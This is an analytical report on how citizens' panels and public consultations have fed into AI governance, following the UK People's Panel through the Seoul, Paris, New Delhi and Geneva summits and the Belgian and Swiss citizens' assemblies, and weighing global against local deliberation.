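Members continued to meet every month on Zoom, which the organisers had not planned. Connected by Data agreed to support the meetings until the end of March 2024 and appealed for sponsors to keep the work going. Janet spoke at a school conference on AI in Truro, and other members joined a workshop on technology in schools. Most of the Panel had committed to staying involved, which suggests they meant what they said about a continuing conversation. But they had volunteered for the Panel, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of anyone else's.

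Although the Panel was heard in this way, there is no clear example of it influencing a decision. The UK government does not appear to have published any response to the recommendations. It knew about the Panel, since an official from the technology department had answered members' questions on 2 November, and Tennison and Davies say that people from government saw the presentation. But it had not commissioned the exercise and was under no obligation to reply. In a review of evidence from around the time of the Summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute described doubts about whether governments were able or willing to take the results of public participation seriously.

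Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25* lists an article in *Science* on citizens' assemblies and AI among the publications that cite the organisation, but a journal citation is not evidence of a change in policy. The founder intended the organisation to last three to five years, and in 2026 Connected by Data wrote that it had at most one more year to go.

### A standing citizens' body in 2026

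In May 2026, the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* also supported a lasting public role, recommending that the UK government set up a properly resourced standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with the university as its institutional partner. The recommendation came from a one-day event in March, where 99 people, mostly from public bodies, business, universities and civil society, worked at 13 tables. Each table wrote three policy actions per session. The report calls the demand for a standing assembly the day's most significant finding, but attributes it only to "multiple tables".

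The university wrote the recommendations itself, drawing on the discussions, and it has an obvious interest in one that names it as a partner. The event mainly engaged stakeholders, so it shows that people who already work on these questions see a need for a citizens' body. The report leaves open how many people would sit on the assembly, how often they would change and whether ministers would have to answer them. There is no evidence that the People's Panel prompted the proposal.

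In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 60% of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. In the same survey, 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Many of the more than 2,000 adults Opinium polled for Nesta, an innovation charity, wanted a greater public voice, according to Horton (2025) in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*.

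People who feel unheard do not necessarily want a citizens' assembly, however. A petition asking the government to hold a national assembly on AI and enact its recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures (Parallel Parliament, *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*). This gives no sign of a popular movement, though few people may have seen the petition, and some supporters of an assembly would not want its advice to be binding.

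The Panel's demand for binding rules has not fared much better. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the technology minister effectively ruled out an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future. By October 2026, the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

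A transparency standard requires government departments to publish information about algorithms they use (Government Digital Service, 2026). This covers part of what the Panel meant by transparency, but the standard applies to the public sector, not to private developers.

On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI". In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he describes talks with AI companies, other leaders and the government's AI Security Institute. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and to tell governments and the public about risks. This is close to the purpose of the flight recorder, though nothing links his proposal to the Panel. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions no citizens' body and quotes him as saying that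 AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

A serious argument for that position is that voters can remove a government but not a randomly selected panel. This counts against giving such a panel the final say, but it is a much weaker objection to an advisory assembly, which would leave the decisions with ministers.

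## Public participation at the summits after Bletchley

In a February 2024 bulletin, Connected by Data drew on its experience with the Panel to ask organisers of future summits and conferences to run a deliberative review alongside them. It also asked sponsors to set aside money for public engagement and work with independent facilitators, and decision-makers to treat such reviews as a key input.

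The first request specified "members of the public from affected communities". A small group chosen by lottery often includes no one AI has harmed, so an organiser would have to reserve some seats for them.

### Seoul and Paris

The second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, and there is no clear sign of a public deliberation there. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how civil society took part at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but mentions Seoul only in passing. Tennison's review in the Deccan Herald goes straight from Bletchley Park to Paris. Both could have overlooked a small event, so this is weak evidence that none took place.

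France consulted far more people before its AI Action Summit of February 2025. From 16 September to 4 November 2024, the online platform Make.org asked the public how AI could serve the public good. According to *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 people took part. They submitted 575 proposals, of which Make.org accepted 502, and cast 121,325 votes for, against or neutral.

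The analysts counted a proposal as consensual if more than 60% of its votes were in favour, and as controversial if less than 60% were in favour and more than 15% were against. They set aside borderline cases and grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. Voters liked training in the ethical use of AI, labels for AI-generated content and common global rules. They were divided over teaching AI in schools and over banning the technology altogether.

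Online voters also agreed that someone should manage AI's effect on jobs, but were divided over wider retraining programmes, including proposals to make companies train their staff. These proposals were close to one of the Panel's more specific recommendations, that employers pay for retraining.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, consulted over 200 experts from universities, unions and other organisations on five continents. Its partners in the wider exercise included Make.org, the French Digital Council and two university institutes. Its summary on the website of PAIRS (a symposium on participatory AI) lists five priorities for the summit, including international scientific cooperation on AI risks, a report card on companies' commitments, and a leaderboard for energy-efficient AI.

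Participants in this online consultation could vote without studying the subject or hearing the other side, so it was not deliberation, however many people joined in. The average participant cast about ten votes (121,325 / 11,661 ≈ 10.4), judging only about 2% of the accepted proposals. Participants also chose to take part, so the percentages don't show what the French public thought.

Voters in the consultation supported gradually using AI to improve public services while keeping a role for humans, but were divided over using it to streamline public administration, which could mean replacing some staff. The difference may have been about jobs, speed or simply the wording. A facilitator could have asked, and people might have changed their minds after hearing each other's reasons. Unlike the Panel, however, the consultation let thousands of people put forward their own ideas without needing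 a place in a small group.

The consultation's organisers said they would pass the results to the summit's working groups, a more official route than the Panel had. But The Future Society's summary sets out what the summit should do and does not report what it did. Tennison thought France had made a genuine attempt to gather views from around the world, but that the wish to promote French innovation and attract investment had driven the agenda. Governments and philanthropists announced €400 million over five years for AI in the public interest. The funding fits one of the consultation's priorities, though there is no evidence that the consultation led to it. Tennison pointed out that the sum was tiny compared with the more than $200 billion invested in AI in 2025.

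The closest thing to a deliberative review in Paris was a student citizens' assembly organised by the École normale supérieure and Yale University during the summit. Nearly 70 people took part and developed local and global proposals. The assembly was the first activity of the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, founded by the participation consultancy Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives*, written by two members of Missions Publiques and published by Democracy Without Borders, describes the coalition's plans.

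They planned to involve 10,000 ordinary people from more than 100 countries in 2025 and 2026, through local dialogues and a global deliberative poll. The participants would match their country's population by age, gender and education. The British, French and Swiss governments had joined, along with more than 80 companies and civil society organisations. An earlier Missions Publiques project on the future of the internet had involved more than 5,500 people in 77 countries.

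The coalition was still active in March 2026, when Antoine Vergne of Missions Publiques presented it at an online meeting. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) mentions the presentation but gives no results from the poll. It is unclear whether the poll took place.

### New Delhi

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 participants at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley Park. The India summit was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. The Indian government also set up working groups before the summit and put civil society sessions on the main programme.

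Few of these people had access to the leaders. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Tennison also says that the programme excluded most attendees that day and that organisers had brought in students to raise the numbers. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, welcomed the open admission but criticised the exclusion of civil society from the main discussions.

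These critics all want a larger role for civil society, but Hickok and colleagues had good reason to judge the New Delhi summit generously, because they had organised a side event there for more than 400 people. They credit India with giving researchers and campaigners from poorer countries more opportunities to take part. But they object that governments let civil society speak at the summits while giving it almost no part in setting the agenda or making decisions. The 600,000 figure is not evidence against this, because it includes everyone who attended, whether or not anyone asked for their views.

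The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) took place alongside both the Paris and New Delhi summits. Tennison, whose organisation helped to run it, describes attendees including campaigners resisting AI, academics assessing public audits and some industry staff who use deliberation in developing AI. Alanoca and Okolo see such side events as increasingly formal spaces for people left out of the main agenda. PAIRS is useful for sharing methods, but it brings together people who work on participation, so it is stakeholder engagement rather than public participation. Its existence could also help a host defend excluding critics from the main agenda, since they already have another forum.

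### Plans for Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In the months before it, a series of events called Road to Geneva will include consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The plans don't mention a public deliberation.

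Some consultation has already taken place, in the form of stakeholder engagement. At the Swiss government's invitation, the foundation ICT4Peace held a roundtable and an online call for input. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* gives a total of 55 written submissions, 52 of them with substantive content. In May 2026, Swiss officials joined an online workshop with more than 65 people from civil society, research, business and government. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that participants wanted money for travel, help with visas and a formal role for civil society in setting the agenda.

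Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the Geneva summit, has made participation in AI by everyone, including developing countries, one of its themes, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). But a country can take part through its ministers and companies without giving its citizens a say.

Connected by Data and its allies have expanded their original request into a Citizens' Track, which would feed the results of public deliberations from around the world into global meetings. The democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry helped host the first planning meeting in March 2026. Connected by Data co-organised the track's launch on 7 July at the Geneva Graduate Institute (Connected by Data, 2026). *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a workshop the next day on how to link the track to the 2027 summit and the UN's Global Dialogue on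 AI Governance, a new forum that first met that week.

The proposal calls for the leaders of these forums to create "docking points" where they would consider evidence from public deliberations. According to Davies in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, it also calls for funders to pay for local assemblies and the institutions that would connect them. This would give the public a more lasting role than a separate review of each event, but more organisations would need to cooperate. The Swiss plans published in August, five weeks after the launch, don't mention the track.

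They also don't take up the request about sponsors. The main event will cost around 6 million Swiss francs, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) promises that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda. That is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't commit any of the sponsors' money to public engagement.

Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and independent experts should check how developers manage risks. Governments and the public should hear about those risks, and the public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good.

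The public would therefore receive information and reassurance but would have no stated role in deciding what the compact requires. This could change, because the government has so far published only an outline. The government could also consult people at home before negotiating, which would be easier than bringing citizens into a G20 meeting.

### Two larger deliberations

In early 2024, the Belgian presidency of the Council of the European Union organised a citizens' panel on AI. At the end of 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to organise an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. Both were much larger than the People's Panel, although the Swiss assembly met for the same number of days.

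| Deliberation | Who commissioned or organised it | Members | Length | Who had to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Connected by Data | 12, later 11 | Four days, plus a first session online | Nobody |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | Belgian EU presidency | 60 | Three weekends | No duty reported |
| EPFL assembly, 2025 | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | 40 | Four days over two weekends | No duty reported |

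The Belgian panel had the closest links to people in power. Its members presented nine messages at a three-hour event and questioned members of the European Parliament, industry representatives and a Belgian minister. In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, Davies reports that people at the event still asked where the work would go next and how it would have any influence. Although it was officially commissioned, the panel also complained of limited interest from the Belgian media. Davies acknowledged that the People's Panel had missed its own target for mainstream coverage.

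Members of the Belgian panel were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and in an unusually specific message they recommended moving them to the high-risk category. They avoided the subject of AI in defence, partly "because as citizens we are against war", one presenter said. When members choose their own subjects, they can leave out questions that governments still have to answer.

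EPFL recruited participants more carefully than Connected by Data had time to. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 completed a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 of them at random, adjusting the odds so that the group matched the population on traits such as age, education and political views.

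The questionnaire also measured some of the bias that volunteering introduces. People with a university-level education made up 44% of respondents but 49% of volunteers, and the draw brought their share down to 37.5%. Right-leaning respondents were less willing to attend, and the draw corrected only part of that gap. Only about one in ten people answered the letter, and these figures don't capture any bias in who did.

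Thirty-nine members completed a survey at the end, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The members heard several speakers, including two politicians from different parties, but a professor at the EPFL AI Center gave the scientific introduction. One of their 20 proposals called for long-term funding for AI research and gave EPFL as one example. EPFL, as the organiser, stood to benefit from this proposal, just as the People's Panel's organiser stood to benefit from its call for more participation. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though they would have had difficulty noticing if an argument had been left out.

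EPFL's members wanted retraining and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, which resembles the People's Panel's retraining fund. The Belgian panel also wanted to "leave no-one behind". Three groups with different organisers were therefore concerned about people who lose out from AI, which makes it less likely that the People's Panel got this concern from its organisers or from the AI Fringe.

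### Event, global or local

A review tied to a summit is well timed, because ministers, companies and journalists are already paying attention and members can respond to what leaders have just said. It can also be quick to organise, which suits a series of summits that are planned late. Switzerland, for example, secured the 2027 summit only in February 2026.

But the review tends to come after the decisions. The Panel reported the day after the Summit closed, so its advice could affect only later meetings. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no permanent secretariat to pass that advice on. A panel that met several months before a summit could influence the agenda, though it would be advising on the event instead of reviewing it.

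Davies and Colom (2025) argue in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* for a permanent way to include citizens in the UN's new forum. Under a permanent arrangement, citizens could keep pressing their recommendations from year to year without relying on each host's goodwill. The arrangement could also include people whom a panel from the host country would leave out, such as residents of a drought-affected area with a new data centre. Davies and Colom cite five possible methods, including a citizens' review of global meetings, so the Panel's format could become part of a permanent system.

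Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, object that no global public authority has the power to enforce a citizens' assembly's recommendations. They also think global deliberation produces advice too general to use. Their example is a global assembly on climate whose declaration consisted of seven high-level statements, one of which called the Paris Agreement "humanity's best chance". They found it hard to identify any concrete effect of the assembly beyond the participants' experience.

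A global assembly might give more useful advice on a narrower question, such as how soon a developer should tell other countries about a serious incident. The advice would still take effect only if governments adopted it. An assembly of 100 people also could not include someone from every country. Davies and Colom add that companies could help pay for global deliberation but might co-opt it.

Verhulst and Chwalisz would spend the money on local and regional assemblies instead. People in different places may want different rules for AI in healthcare, and they can more easily see whether a nearby institution has acted on their advice. A university, for example, could ask an assembly how students and teachers should use generative AI, then adopt the resulting policy itself.

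Tennison and Davies also think decisions about using AI depend on context. People might accept software that sends police patrols to streets with many burglaries, but object if it leads to more stop and search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities. They might welcome a chatbot that fixes their broadband, but not one that replaces proper mental health support. A global assembly could hardly settle such cases, because the answer depends on who lives in the area and what the system replaces.

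Local deliberation is limited because some of the most important decisions are made elsewhere. A city can stop its police from using a system, but it can't control how a company abroad trains its next model or whether the company releases it. If that model makes a biological attack easier, the city's residents face the risk whatever their assembly decided.

Verhulst and Chwalisz accept that global governance has a place, and also propose citizens' assemblies on EU policy because the EU makes some of the most important AI laws. Their argument is therefore mainly that people should deliberate where an institution can act on the result, and distance matters less. The Belgian panel's advice on deepfakes meets this condition because the EU can amend the AI Act. A review of a summit meets it only if a government that attended is prepared to respond.
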